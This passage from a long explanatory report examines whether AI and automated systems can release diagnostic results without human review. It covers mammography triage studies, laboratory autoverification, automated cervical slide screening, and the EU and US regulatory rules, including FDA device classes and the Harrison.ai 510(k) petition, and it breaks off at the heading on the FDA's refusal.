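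The two readers in German screening work independently. If either finds a mammogram suspicious, they discuss it at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In PRAIM, the 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use Vara's software. It tagged 56.7% of all mammograms as normal in the worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the software's "safety net" showed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

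At least one radiologist used the software to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, and the researchers compared these women with 201,079 whose radiologists had not used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

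The adjustment matters because some radiologists used Vara's viewer for the mammograms it had tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The researchers had to replace their original analysis plan, but their results held up under several alternative methods.

Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, including those the AI tagged as normal. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* makes the criticism that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, while Vara's CE mark covers autonomous triage.

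Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

Leaving tagged mammograms unread lowered the gain in cancer detection from 17.6% to 16.7%. The remaining gain does not show that leaving mammograms unread finds more cancer, because most of it came from the safety net, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses and works only when a radiologist reads the mammogram.

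That loss is small, because across both groups radiologists found only 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged mammograms, or one in about 5,800. To find them, they recalled 3,067 women, or 68 for each cancer, compared with about seven for each cancer in the study as a whole. A screening programme might reasonably decide that its radiologists could find more cancers by spending the time it takes to read tagged mammograms on other work.

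The share of reading time saved would be smaller than the share of mammograms tagged, because radiologists already read tagged mammograms faster, in an average of 39 seconds against 67 for the others. In the group that used the software, tagged mammograms therefore took up about 46% of the reading time, although they were 59% of the total.

The 45 cancers may also understate what radiologists would find if they did not know about the tag. Radiologists in the comparison group found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged mammograms, or 0.23 per 1,000. Those in the software group found 20 among 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. At the comparison group's rate, all the tagged mammograms together would have yielded about 61 cancers. Radiologists may look less carefully at a mammogram that software has already called normal. But the numbers are small, the groups were not randomized, and radiologists in the software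 group recalled a slightly larger share of the women with tagged mammograms.

The scenario also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did in the study. About 14 per 1,000 of these would have a screen-detected cancer, compared with about 6 per 1,000 when the tagged mammograms are included. Nash and colleagues worry that chest radiologists who rarely see normal films may lose confidence in calling a film normal. If the same happened in breast screening, recalls would fall by less than in the scenario.

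The scenario kept two readers for all untagged mammograms, but the certified arrangement requires only that at least one radiologist read them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. PRAIM's calculation therefore covers removing both readers from the tagged mammograms, but not also removing one reader from the rest.

### The Swedish randomised trial

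Cancers that screening misses are often diagnosed as interval cancers, after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. PRAIM's researchers have not yet reported interval cancers, because they need two to three years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports them for the Swedish MASAI trial, in which 105,934 women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

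In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their test for being no worse. The trial did not establish a reduction, because its data are also compatible with an increase of 18%, although the news service ecancer reported a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

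Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though this comparison is descriptive only. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

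In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. The trial is good evidence that software can select which mammograms need a second reader, but it cannot show that some need no reader, because a radiologist could catch what the software missed.

A similar trial of unread mammograms might also be inconclusive. PRAIM's 45 cancers amount to about 0.1 per 1,000 women screened. If all of them went unnoticed and became interval cancers, MASAI's interval cancer rate of 1.76 per 1,000 would rise to about 1.86. That is an increase of less than 6%, and a trial with a 20% margin could accept a system that caused it. Detecting such a small increase with the usual 80% power would take roughly three million women in each group. A more practical study would have radiologists read the cleared mammograms without knowing that the software had cleared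 them, and count the cancers they found.

The results of Google's mammography software might not transfer to other sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of the software on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services, followed by a trial run at 12 sites that did not affect patients' care. The software found more cancers than the first human reader on the past mammograms, but the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold for live services because the data had shifted.

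### The argument over unread mammograms

Vara argues that screening programmes cannot keep reading every mammogram twice when radiologists are scarce and nearly all mammograms are normal. It accepts that a good result in one study does not guarantee good performance elsewhere, and proposes monitoring each site continuously. PRAIM supports the argument against reading every mammogram twice, since radiologists found few cancers among the mammograms tagged as normal. Reading these mammograms also has drawbacks, including thousands of recalls for women who turn out not to have cancer.

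Some breast radiologists are not persuaded by autonomous screening. Amy Patel, who runs a breast centre in Missouri, told Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, that she does not think it is inherently bad, but she questions whether the evidence and regulation are strong enough to justify removing the human reader. She also worries that an algorithm may go wrong in unintended ways despite monitoring. Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School sees AI as a way to give radiologists more time for complex cases and for patients.

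Some radiologists, like Vara, have money at stake. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh told Hall that autonomous reading could sharply reduce the pay of those who earn much of their income from screening.

The disagreement is partly about whether it is enough to show that software misses few cancers that radiologists would have found, or whether studies must show that women do as well when nobody reads their mammograms. PRAIM provides a fairly reassuring estimate of missed cancers, but neither PRAIM nor MASAI directly measures how women do without a human reader. Vara itself says that the certificate opens the way to wider prospective research on autonomous systems.

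### Where the systems report alone

Of the three products, IDx-DR has the clearest record of autonomous use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report of deployment in more than 1,000 clinics, where the software reads the images without physician review at the time of the visit.

ChestLink has held its certificate since 2022, but published accounts from two hospitals describe more cautious uses. At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, full automation of chest X-ray reports "proved premature", according to Oxipit, because the software could not easily take the clinical context into account. The hospital instead uses ChestLink to label films as normal or abnormal in the radiologist's worklist. A hospital in Cyprus has adopted a package that Oxipit describes as "semi-autonomous reporting". Neither account shows the hospital releasing normal reports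 that no radiologist has read. Nash and colleagues consider autonomous reporting unlawful at present in the United Kingdom, because a human operator must sign the report.

Vara announced its certificate on 2 September 2026 (TechRepublic, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review*, 2026). European programmes may now adopt autonomous triage if their national guidelines permit it. Neither Vara's announcement nor the press coverage identifies a programme that has done so, and the company said it did not expect immediate adoption.

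Sweden has gone furthest in replacing human readings of mammograms in routine screening. Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm first tested software from the Korean company Lunit in a study of 55,581 women. AuntMinnie reports that the study compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists, and also explored reading by AI alone. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. A human still read every mammogram, because the study compared these combinations on the same women.

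The hospital has used the software in place of one of its two readers since 2023, for about 78,000 examinations a year, according to Lunit (2025). In September 2026, Lunit announced that its software would provide "autonomous second reading" at more sites in the Stockholm region, as Hall reports. The first reader at these sites would still be human.

England's health service has begun a larger trial of the same kind of change. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The trial will test whether most mammograms need one specialist instead of two. A specialist will still see every scan.

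## When may a laboratory result be released without human review?

Clinical laboratories have for many years used autoverification to release results without human review. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a system in which 77.8% of thyroid blood test results passed the software's checks.

A laboratory may generally release a result without human review if its director has approved the rules for doing so, staff have tested them, and someone can switch them off. Different rules apply to slides of cells and tissue. In 1998, US regulators allowed a machine to clear some cervical slides without a person reading them, but under the labels of more recent AI products, a professional makes the diagnosis.

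### One potassium result

The checks often run in middleware, software that connects the analysers to the laboratory's information system. *Design and evaluation of a LIS based autoverification system for coagulation assays* lists the usual checks, including quality control, instrument flags, critical values and comparison with the patient's earlier results.

Suppose an analyser reports a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L for a patient who had 4.2 the day before. Levels in most healthy adults are between about 3.5 and 5. The sample is haemolysed, meaning some red blood cells have burst. Red cells contain more than 20 times as much potassium as the fluid around them, so the reading will be too high. The limits in this table are invented because each laboratory sets its own.

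| Check | What the software compares | The potassium of 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The latest reading of a control sample with its known value | Passes: a control of 4.0 read 4.1 |
| Instrument flags | Warnings from the analyser, such as a clot or too little sample | Passes: no warnings |
| Measuring range | The result with the range in which the method is accurate | Passes: the range is 1 to 10 |
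| Interference indices | The sample's haemolysis, fat and bilirubin (a yellow pigment) with set limits | Fails: 2 g/L of free haemoglobin, against a limit of 1 |
| Critical values | The result with levels that call for an urgent phone call | Fails: the limit is 6.2 |
| Last result | The change since the earlier result with the largest expected change | Fails: it rose 62%, against a limit of 13% |

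The 13% limit comes from the delta-check formula for healthy people, using 1.5% imprecision and 4.5% natural variation. The software would hold the result for any one of the three failures.

A technologist then has to decide how to handle the result. If each gram of free haemoglobin per litre adds roughly 0.3 mmol/L of potassium, haemolysis accounts for only 0.6 mmol/L of the 2.6 mmol/L rise. The patient's true potassium could still be about 6.2 mmol/L, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. Reporting 6.8 without comment could lead to unnecessary treatment, but dismissing it as an artefact could leave a dangerous condition untreated. The technologist would normally phone the ward and ask for a fresh sample.

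Haemolysis can also make an abnormal result look normal. If the patient's true potassium had fallen to 3.0, a badly haemolysed sample might read 4.2, the same as the day before. The result would pass every check in the table except the interference index.

Logical rules compare different tests on the same sample. Contamination with potassium-EDTA raises the measured potassium and lowers the calcium, so a laboratory can hold any sample with a high potassium and an implausibly low calcium. The thyroid system had ten logical rules, 12 instrument flags, a set of range limits and a two-step comparison with earlier results. Its developers designed it using 1.2 million results and tested it on another 81,713. After they adjusted it, the share of results that passed rose from 75.2% to 77.8%, and the median time to a result fell from 122 to 89 minutes. New patients have no earlier results to compare,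 but the other rules still apply.

A pass rate measures how much work the software saves. A laboratory could reach 100% by turning off every rule, so the rate does not show how many released results were wrong. To find that out, staff would have to review results the software would have released and count those they would have held.

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for judging automatic release. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes manual review as subjective and heavily dependent on experience, because the reviewer must weigh the patient's age, diagnosis, earlier results and instrument warnings together. *Development and implementation of an LIS based validation system for autoverification* says reviewers are prone to inertia and errors of judgement.

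### What the standards require

The main guidelines come from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which develops them by consensus. CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (AUTO10, 2006) gives laboratories a framework for designing, testing and customising rules for their own patients. CLSI explicitly leaves out the limits that determine which results are held for review. A hospital with a large kidney unit will see many high potassium results that are real, so limits suited to a family practice would hold too many of them.

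According to CLSI's outline, the guideline covers testing the logic, handling updates to the rules and software, periodic revalidation, and selective suppression of autoverification. CLSI's *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (AUTO15, 2019) adds advice on when people should intervene and on particular fields, such as chemistry, coagulation and infectious disease. CLSI reaffirmed it in 2025.

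ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires a laboratory that releases results automatically to specify and approve its criteria for doing so. The staff responsible for releasing results must understand these criteria. Staff must validate the criteria before use, review them regularly and check them again after changes that could affect them. They must be able to identify which results the software held for review and, where appropriate, who reviewed them and when. The laboratory must be able to suspend automated release quickly.

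The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, has similar requirements in its checklists. The laboratory director must approve autoverification, and the laboratory must test it at the start and after relevant changes. The software may release a result only if recent quality control was acceptable, and the laboratory must record which results the software released. Staff also need a procedure for suspending autoverification.

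Suppose the potassium control, which should read 4.0, reads 4.6 at ten in the morning after a good reading at six. Staff can stop the automatic release of potassium results from that analyser and continue releasing sodium results. They then need the record to find every potassium result released since six, so that they can repeat the tests and phone the doctors whose patients' results have changed.

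US laboratories must also follow federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which do not require a person to approve each potassium result. The regulations make the laboratory director responsible for the laboratory's overall operation. The laboratory must confirm that control samples meet its limits before it reports patients' results, and it must alert the doctor immediately to a life-threatening value.

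The CLIA rules are much stricter about tissue. A qualified person, usually a pathologist, must sign every tissue report, and an electronic signature must come from the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis. Software that issued biopsy reports by itself would therefore conflict with CLIA, even if the FDA authorised it. For cervical slides, a trained technologist may report a negative result, but a pathologist must review abnormal slides. The laboratory must also have someone rescreen at least 10% of the cases technologists call negative.

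### Cervical slides that no person read

The closest precedent for rule-out in imaging is cervical screening. In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a technologist checks the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* lists the 1995 approval of AutoPap, a machine that scanned these slides. At first, laboratories could use it only to recheck slides that a person had read as negative, according to CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*.

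AutoPap's manufacturer, NeoPath, wanted the device to screen slides first and remove some from human review. An FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing the machine with conventional review, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath later presented data from about 31,500 slides, Citeline's *In Brief* reports. The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reports that the panel voted 8–0 in January 1998 to recommend approval with conditions.

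The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. BEUDAMED's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the record, sets out its limits:

- The machine could identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review.
- It also had to select at least 15% of processed slides for a second manual review.
- Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated as high risk.
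- Trained staff had to operate it under the direct supervision of a qualified supervisor or laboratory manager.

High-risk slides included those from women with bleeding after menopause, an earlier abnormal result or a previous diagnosis of human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*.

These conditions limited how much the machine reduced the number of readings. Out of 10,000 processed slides, staff would read at least 7,500 and reread 1,500 of them, for a total of at least 9,000 readings. Reading every slide and rescreening a tenth of the negative ones takes nearly 11,000 readings. Clearing a quarter of the slides by machine therefore reduced the readings by less than a fifth.

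*The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) compared conventional screening with AutoPap-assisted screening on the same slides. Technologists first screened the slides conventionally, with 10% random rescreening. The researchers then ran the slides through AutoPap, filed about 25% as normal and gave the rest to technologists, who had the machine's ranking when they screened them. Technologists also rescreened the highest-ranked slides, about 15%. When the two approaches disagreed, the researchers determined the correct answer through a separate process. The study included more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

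The AutoPap approach found more abnormal slides and improved specificity. Because people had read every slide, the researchers could check for abnormalities among those the machine had cleared. But they re-examined slides only when the two approaches disagreed, so they could not detect abnormalities that both had missed. The gain may have come mainly from rescreening the most suspicious slides instead of a random tenth, much as the gain in the German PRAIM study came largely from the safety net.

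In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, AutoPap failed to qualify 977 of 9,665 specimens (about one in ten) for scanning, and 12 of these were abnormal.

### What became of AutoPap

The machine was later renamed FocalPoint, and in 2001 the FDA approved it for slides made from cells suspended in liquid, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. Its strongest independent test was *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British trial of cervical screening in Greater Manchester that included samples from 72,837 women. The trial assigned a third of the samples to manual reading only and the rest to both manual and automation-assisted reading. When the two readings differed, the woman's care was based on the worse result.

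FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review. These slides contained 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+ (moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer). Clearing the same share of slides at random would have missed about 22% of cases. About 1.5% of the women in the two-reading group had CIN2+, so at that rate roughly one in 490 cleared slides would come from a woman with CIN2+. When Kitchener and colleagues restricted the analysis to routine screening samples, the software would have missed less than 1% of cases.

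In the trial, people read the cleared slides without knowing which samples would also go through the machine. No trial with this design yet exists for unread mammograms. The trial probably still missed some disease, because women whose readings were all negative did not usually have a biopsy.

Automation-assisted human reading, in which software selected areas of a slide for a person to examine under an automated microscope, did less well. It was 8% less sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading, although staff could read 60% to 80% more slides per day. Most missed cases occurred because the person did not recognise an abnormality that the software had shown, and staff found the work more monotonous. The two results are hard to compare directly because FocalPoint cleared only the least suspicious slides and left the difficult ones to people. They still show that adding a human reviewer does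 not guarantee greater safety.

Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing automation-assisted reading but considered the "no further review" function worth pursuing. England's screening authorities then approved that function for use in health service laboratories, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. Wales had begun using FocalPoint by October 2012. Staff there manually checked about 20% of the samples classified as negative by the machine before reporting them, according to *Technological advances*.

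The need for the machine then fell when screening programmes began testing for HPV first and examining cells mainly from women who had the virus. *Technological advances* predicted that this could make "no further review" obsolete, because there would be far fewer slides to read. Women with HPV are also at higher risk, so a larger share of the slides a machine cleared would probably be abnormal. AutoPap's original conditions treated an HPV diagnosis as a reason for human review.

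BD, the product's current manufacturer, still advertises the option of leaving up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides unread. The FDA approved replacement imaging parts for the product in November 2021, according to BEUDAMED.

### AI that interprets cells and tissue

Newer software for cervical slides can analyse far more detail than AutoPap, but it has less authority under its label. The FDA classifies it as a device that presents areas of interest and helps the user reach a diagnosis. Hologic's Genius, for example, scans the slide and picks out images of suspicious cells. The *Genius Review Station Operator's Manual* (2024) warns that the system does not replace professional review, and that trained cytologists and pathologists are responsible for judging whether the slide is adequate and making the diagnosis.

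*Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening* (Cantley, Jing and colleagues, 2024) compared Genius with microscopy on 319 cases. Genius shows reviewers 30 images, which they can expand to 60, and lets them open the whole slide alongside. Reviewers matched the original diagnosis in 62.1% of cases with Genius and 55.8% with a microscope. The average review took 3.2 minutes with Genius and 5.9 minutes with a microscope. Of 33 cases originally diagnosed as high-grade abnormalities, reviewers called three negative with Genius and four with a microscope.

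The original diagnosis is a weak standard because it was a human judgement about a different slide from the same sample. One author works for Hologic. The study did not test Genius without a human reader.

A reviewer who looks only at the gallery sees only the cells the software selected, so an abnormality the software missed may never be shown. A signed negative report therefore depends on the software more than it appears to, even when the reviewer studies every image. In MAVARIC, reviewers failed to recognise abnormal cells in the gallery more often than the software left them out, but this could differ with newer software.

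Two other studies show different ways of keeping a person involved. In a Chinese trial with 1,920 women, four non-expert pathologists detected 85.7% of abnormalities with AI and 71.3% without it, at similar specificity, according to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026). Rivera Rolon and Santa-Rosario's *Implementing 100% quality control in a cervical cytology workflow* describes a laboratory in Puerto Rico that uses AI to check all its cervical slides as quality control, which is close to AutoPap's first role in 1995. In Britain, the National Screening Committee is still reviewing evidence on digital cytology, according to IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists. IBMS also cites a survey that found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology-related posts.

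Blood-film classifiers photograph white cells on a stained slide and suggest a type for each, such as a normal neutrophil or a possible leukaemia cell. US regulations describe these classifiers as devices that locate the cells and allow an operator to identify and classify them. A person must confirm the cell classification, even when the main analyser's blood count from the same tube can be released by autoverification.

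Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in September 2021, looks for cancer in scanned prostate biopsies. Its label requires the pathologist to review the slide first. If the software detects possible cancer, it then marks the most suspicious spot for another look. The pathologist must still complete the usual full evaluation and may not use the output as the primary diagnosis. According to the FDA, 16 pathologists examined 527 slide images in the supporting study, and the software improved their detection of cancer on individual images by 7.3% on average.

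The phrase "primary diagnosis" can cause confusion because it also appears in the authorisation of slide viewers. In 2017, the FDA allowed the sale of a Philips system that scans slides and displays them on a screen so that a pathologist can make a primary diagnosis without a microscope. The evidence for such a system needs to show that pathologists do about as well with a screen as with a microscope. That evidence does not cover software that interprets the image, which needs its own authorisation even if it runs inside an authorised viewer.

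| Product | What the software does | What its label leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPap, later FocalPoint | Ranks cervical slides and clears up to 25% | Reading all other slides |
| Blood-film classifiers | Find cells and suggest their types | Identifying and classifying the cells |
| Genius | Selects images of suspicious cervical cells | The diagnosis and the adequacy of the slide |
| Paige Prostate | Marks one suspicious spot after the first review | Full evaluation of the slide |
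| Slide viewer | Displays a scanned slide | The whole diagnosis |

### European rules for laboratory software

The European Union regulates software like this under its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022. The regulation covers products that examine samples taken from the body, and sorts them by risk into four classes, A to D. Software for screening for or diagnosing cancer generally falls in Class C, the second-highest. An independent body must assess Class C software, and the manufacturer must provide evidence of its scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance.

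Under the older directive, manufacturers could declare for themselves that most laboratory tests met the rules. Transitional rules allow some of those products to stay on the market, until the end of 2028 for Class C. A hospital therefore needs to ask which rules CE-marked pathology software was assessed under.

European guidance generally does not treat a laboratory information system as a medical device if it manages results that staff could read without it. Software that derives new diagnostic information from those results may count as one. An ordinary autoverification rule, such as one that holds potassium results above 6.2 mmol/L for review, fairly clearly belongs in the first group, but a model that estimates the probability that a sample came from the wrong patient is harder to classify.

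Article 5 of the IVDR also allows hospitals to build and use their own diagnostic software without a CE mark, under certain conditions. The hospital needs a suitable quality management system and a laboratory that complies with ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules, and it may not transfer the software to another organisation. This could allow a hospital laboratory to develop its own machine-learning model, but the hospital would have to justify the model's design and performance.

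### Rules that a model has learned

Researchers want to replace some fixed rules with machine learning because fixed rules hold many results that turn out to be correct. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* cites a study in which a combination of machine learning models passed 89.6% of biochemistry results and produced nearly 80% fewer invalid reports than rule-based systems. It also cites a study of more than 600,000 cases in which models detected mixed-up samples much better than conventional delta checks.

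These figures are promising, but the 89.6% is not directly comparable with the thyroid system's 77.8%, because the laboratories ran different tests on different patients. A model trained on staff's past decisions may also learn their mistakes. If reviewers usually released results from mildly haemolysed samples at the end of a busy shift, the model could learn to release them too.

Many of the controls used for fixed rules also work for a learned model with little change. The director can approve the model for specified tests and patients, and staff can block its output when quality control fails. They can record every release and suspend the model for one analyser. Before the model goes into use, they can run it in the background and compare its decisions with their own.

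A learned model is harder to test than a fixed rule. To test a rule that holds potassium results above 6.2 mmol/L for review, staff can enter 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 and check that the software responds correctly. A learned model may combine 20 measurements, so a potassium of 5.9 might be released with one set of blood counts and held with another. Staff cannot try every combination, so they must estimate the error rate from a sample of cases, which may contain few examples of a rare but dangerous error.

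Changing the potassium limit in a set of rules leaves the sodium rule as it was, but retraining a model can alter its decisions on any result, so a laboratory would need to repeat much more of its testing after each update. It would also need to watch for changes in patients or chemicals that make an unchanged model less accurate.

ISO 15189 requires the staff responsible for releasing results to understand the criteria for automatic release. They can understand that a sample failed because its haemolysis index was too high. A score of 0.83 from a neural network is less informative, which makes it harder for them to decide what to do with a held result and to notice when the model starts holding the wrong ones. CLSI also defines autoverification by its use of predetermined criteria. A model that stays fixed after training might technically meet that definition, but nobody could write down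 its criteria in a form that a technologist could check.

The safest way to start is to let the model hold results but not release any that the fixed rules would stop. If it wrongly flags a tube as another patient's, a technologist loses a few minutes. But if it can release results that the haemolysis limit would stop, any it releases wrongly go straight to the doctor. Letting the model release these results could save more work, but it requires evidence about the results it would release, including the rare ones that could seriously harm a patient.

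Image-reading software is also harder to check automatically because the model produces the finding itself. Autoverification checks a number, such as a potassium level, that the analyser has produced by an established chemical method. It uses information that does not depend on the patient's potassium, such as control samples and haemolysis. A laboratory could run a set of slides with known diagnoses through the image-reading software each morning, which would reveal a faulty scanner or a failed update but not a small cancer that the software had missed on the next patient's slide.

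## What do United States rules require?

No single federal rule requires a person to check the output of diagnostic software. The FDA's device classes describe software that works alongside a clinician. A federal law requires a physician to interpret every mammogram, Medicare pays physicians to interpret images, and states license people to make diagnoses. Even if the FDA authorised an autonomous chest X-ray product, the payment and licensing rules would still apply.

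### How device classes fix the human role

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Software that detects, characterises or triages findings on medical images is usually in Class II. The legal definition of each type of software describes the clinician's role as well as what the software does.

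| Type of software | Section of Title 21 | The clinician's part, in the words of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | 892.2070 | "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | 892.2060 | "Diagnostic and patient management decisions are made by the clinical user" |
| Triage (CADt) | 892.2080 | The standard of care "remains the default option for all cases" |
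| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | 892.2090 | "intended to aid" in finding and characterising disease |

The first definition appears in AGORA's *Medical image analyzer*, the second in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* and the third on the legal site FindLaw. Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* quotes the fourth, which the FDA issued in June 2025.

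The special controls are also written for software that assists a human reader. Under the eCFR text, CADx devices must improve readers' performance. Software that works without a reader could not meet this requirement, however accurate it was.

Individual products carry similar limits. According to the FDA record for DeepTek CXR Analyzer, which Innolitics reproduces, radiologists should look at the original chest X-ray alongside the marked-up copy and should not use the software's output as the primary interpretation. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. According to its record, also from Innolitics, the results should not be used on their own for clinical decisions.

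A manufacturer can breach these limits through advertising alone. RadLogics had clearance for AlphaPoint, an image-processing product, but its website compared the software to a "virtual resident" that initially reviewed scans and produced a report of any abnormalities. AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter* reports that the FDA considered this a major change to the intended use, which the original clearance did not support.

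### What an autonomous product would have to file

To get 510(k) clearance for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, a company would need to identify an existing device with the same intended use. None of the four types in the table would qualify, because they all leave the reading to a clinician.

Federal law automatically puts a new device with no such equivalent in Class III, whatever its risk, as the FDA explains in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The company can then apply for premarket approval, as the maker of the cervical slide reader AutoPap did in the 1990s. It can instead make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place a new type of device in Class I or II because suitable controls can manage its risks. The maker of IDx-DR, the software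 for diabetic eye disease, made a De Novo request.

Once the FDA has created a device class through a De Novo decision, other manufacturers can use the first device in that class as the comparison for their own 510(k) submissions. Competitors would therefore have a shorter route than the first company, which would have to produce evidence for a new kind of device.

The FDA could also use the special controls to set the terms of supervision for the whole class. Federal law allows these controls to include patient registries and surveillance after a product goes on sale. For a class of autonomous chest X-ray software, the FDA could, for example, require manufacturers to have radiologists re-read a sample of the films the software had cleared.

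### What the June 2026 order changed

On 17 June 2026, the FDA published an order (document 2026-12166) that adds section 892.2055 to the federal rules. The section covers a type of device that the FDA had already placed in Class II on 24 February 2023. PolicyRisk lists the order under the heading *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026), but the order does not authorise autonomous reporting or exempt any radiology software from review.

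The FDA issued the order for Caption Health's software, which measures ejection fraction, the share of blood that a chamber of the heart pumps out with each beat. The company made its De Novo request in September 2022, and the FDA granted it five months later. The new section covers software that uses machine learning to produce measurements from medical images and comes with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in the plan future modifications and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan in advance.

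Manufacturers of devices in this class must test the software on data they did not use to develop it, with enough cases to estimate its performance in important patient groups. The label must describe the intended user's expertise and the situations in which the software may fail. It must also include a version history and explain how users will learn about changes.

The heading is accurate in that Class II is easier to enter than Class III, and later manufacturers can compare their products with Caption Health's. But the classification had already been in effect for more than three years when the order was published, and the Federal Register notice states that manufacturers must still submit a 510(k). Manufacturers also could not use a change control plan to turn a measuring tool into one that reports autonomously, because FDA guidance limits these plans to changes within the device's intended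 use.

### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software in more than 40 countries, made a more far-reaching proposal. In October 2025, it petitioned the FDA to let experienced manufacturers sell some new products without a 510(k). The FDA published the request in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December and invited comments until 27 February 2026.

The petition covered all four types of software in the table. It would have let a manufacturer with a clearance for any CADe, CADx or CADe/x product introduce other products of these three types without review. A manufacturer would have needed an earlier triage clearance to do the same with triage software. The existing special controls would have stayed in force, and manufacturers would have had to monitor their products after sale and restrict them to sites that trained users.

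The petition would not have allowed software to work without a reader, since it defined qualified users as people able to interpret the images without the device. Clinicians would still have checked the results for each patient, but the regulator would no longer have checked each new product, so the petition's safety case depended heavily on how well clinicians notice software errors.

By law, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the submission date as 22 October, so the deadline was about 20 April.

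In its comments of 24 February, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) set out its members' concerns and ten changes it wanted if the FDA granted the petition, but it did not ask the FDA to refuse outright. Members doubted that one clearance showed a manufacturer could develop every other kind of product. They also worried that a company might seek an easy clearance just to qualify for the exemption.

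The College proposed limiting exemptions to the same type of device, similar technology and a related kind of imaging. For example, a clearance for chest X-ray software would not have covered software for three-dimensional chest CT, but experience with chest CT could have counted towards abdominal CT. The College also wanted manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry that compared performance across sites.

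Members of the American College of Radiology (ACR) expected that less review by the FDA would shift work to hospitals. Large institutions might be able to test products themselves, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. Existing reports of problems would give these practices limited help because, according to ACR, radiologists who disagree with the software usually record their own conclusion without reporting the disagreement to the FDA's database of device problems.

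The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) agreed that the petition identified real difficulties but opposed the 510(k) exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful. Most comments also opposed it, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

### Why the FDA refused

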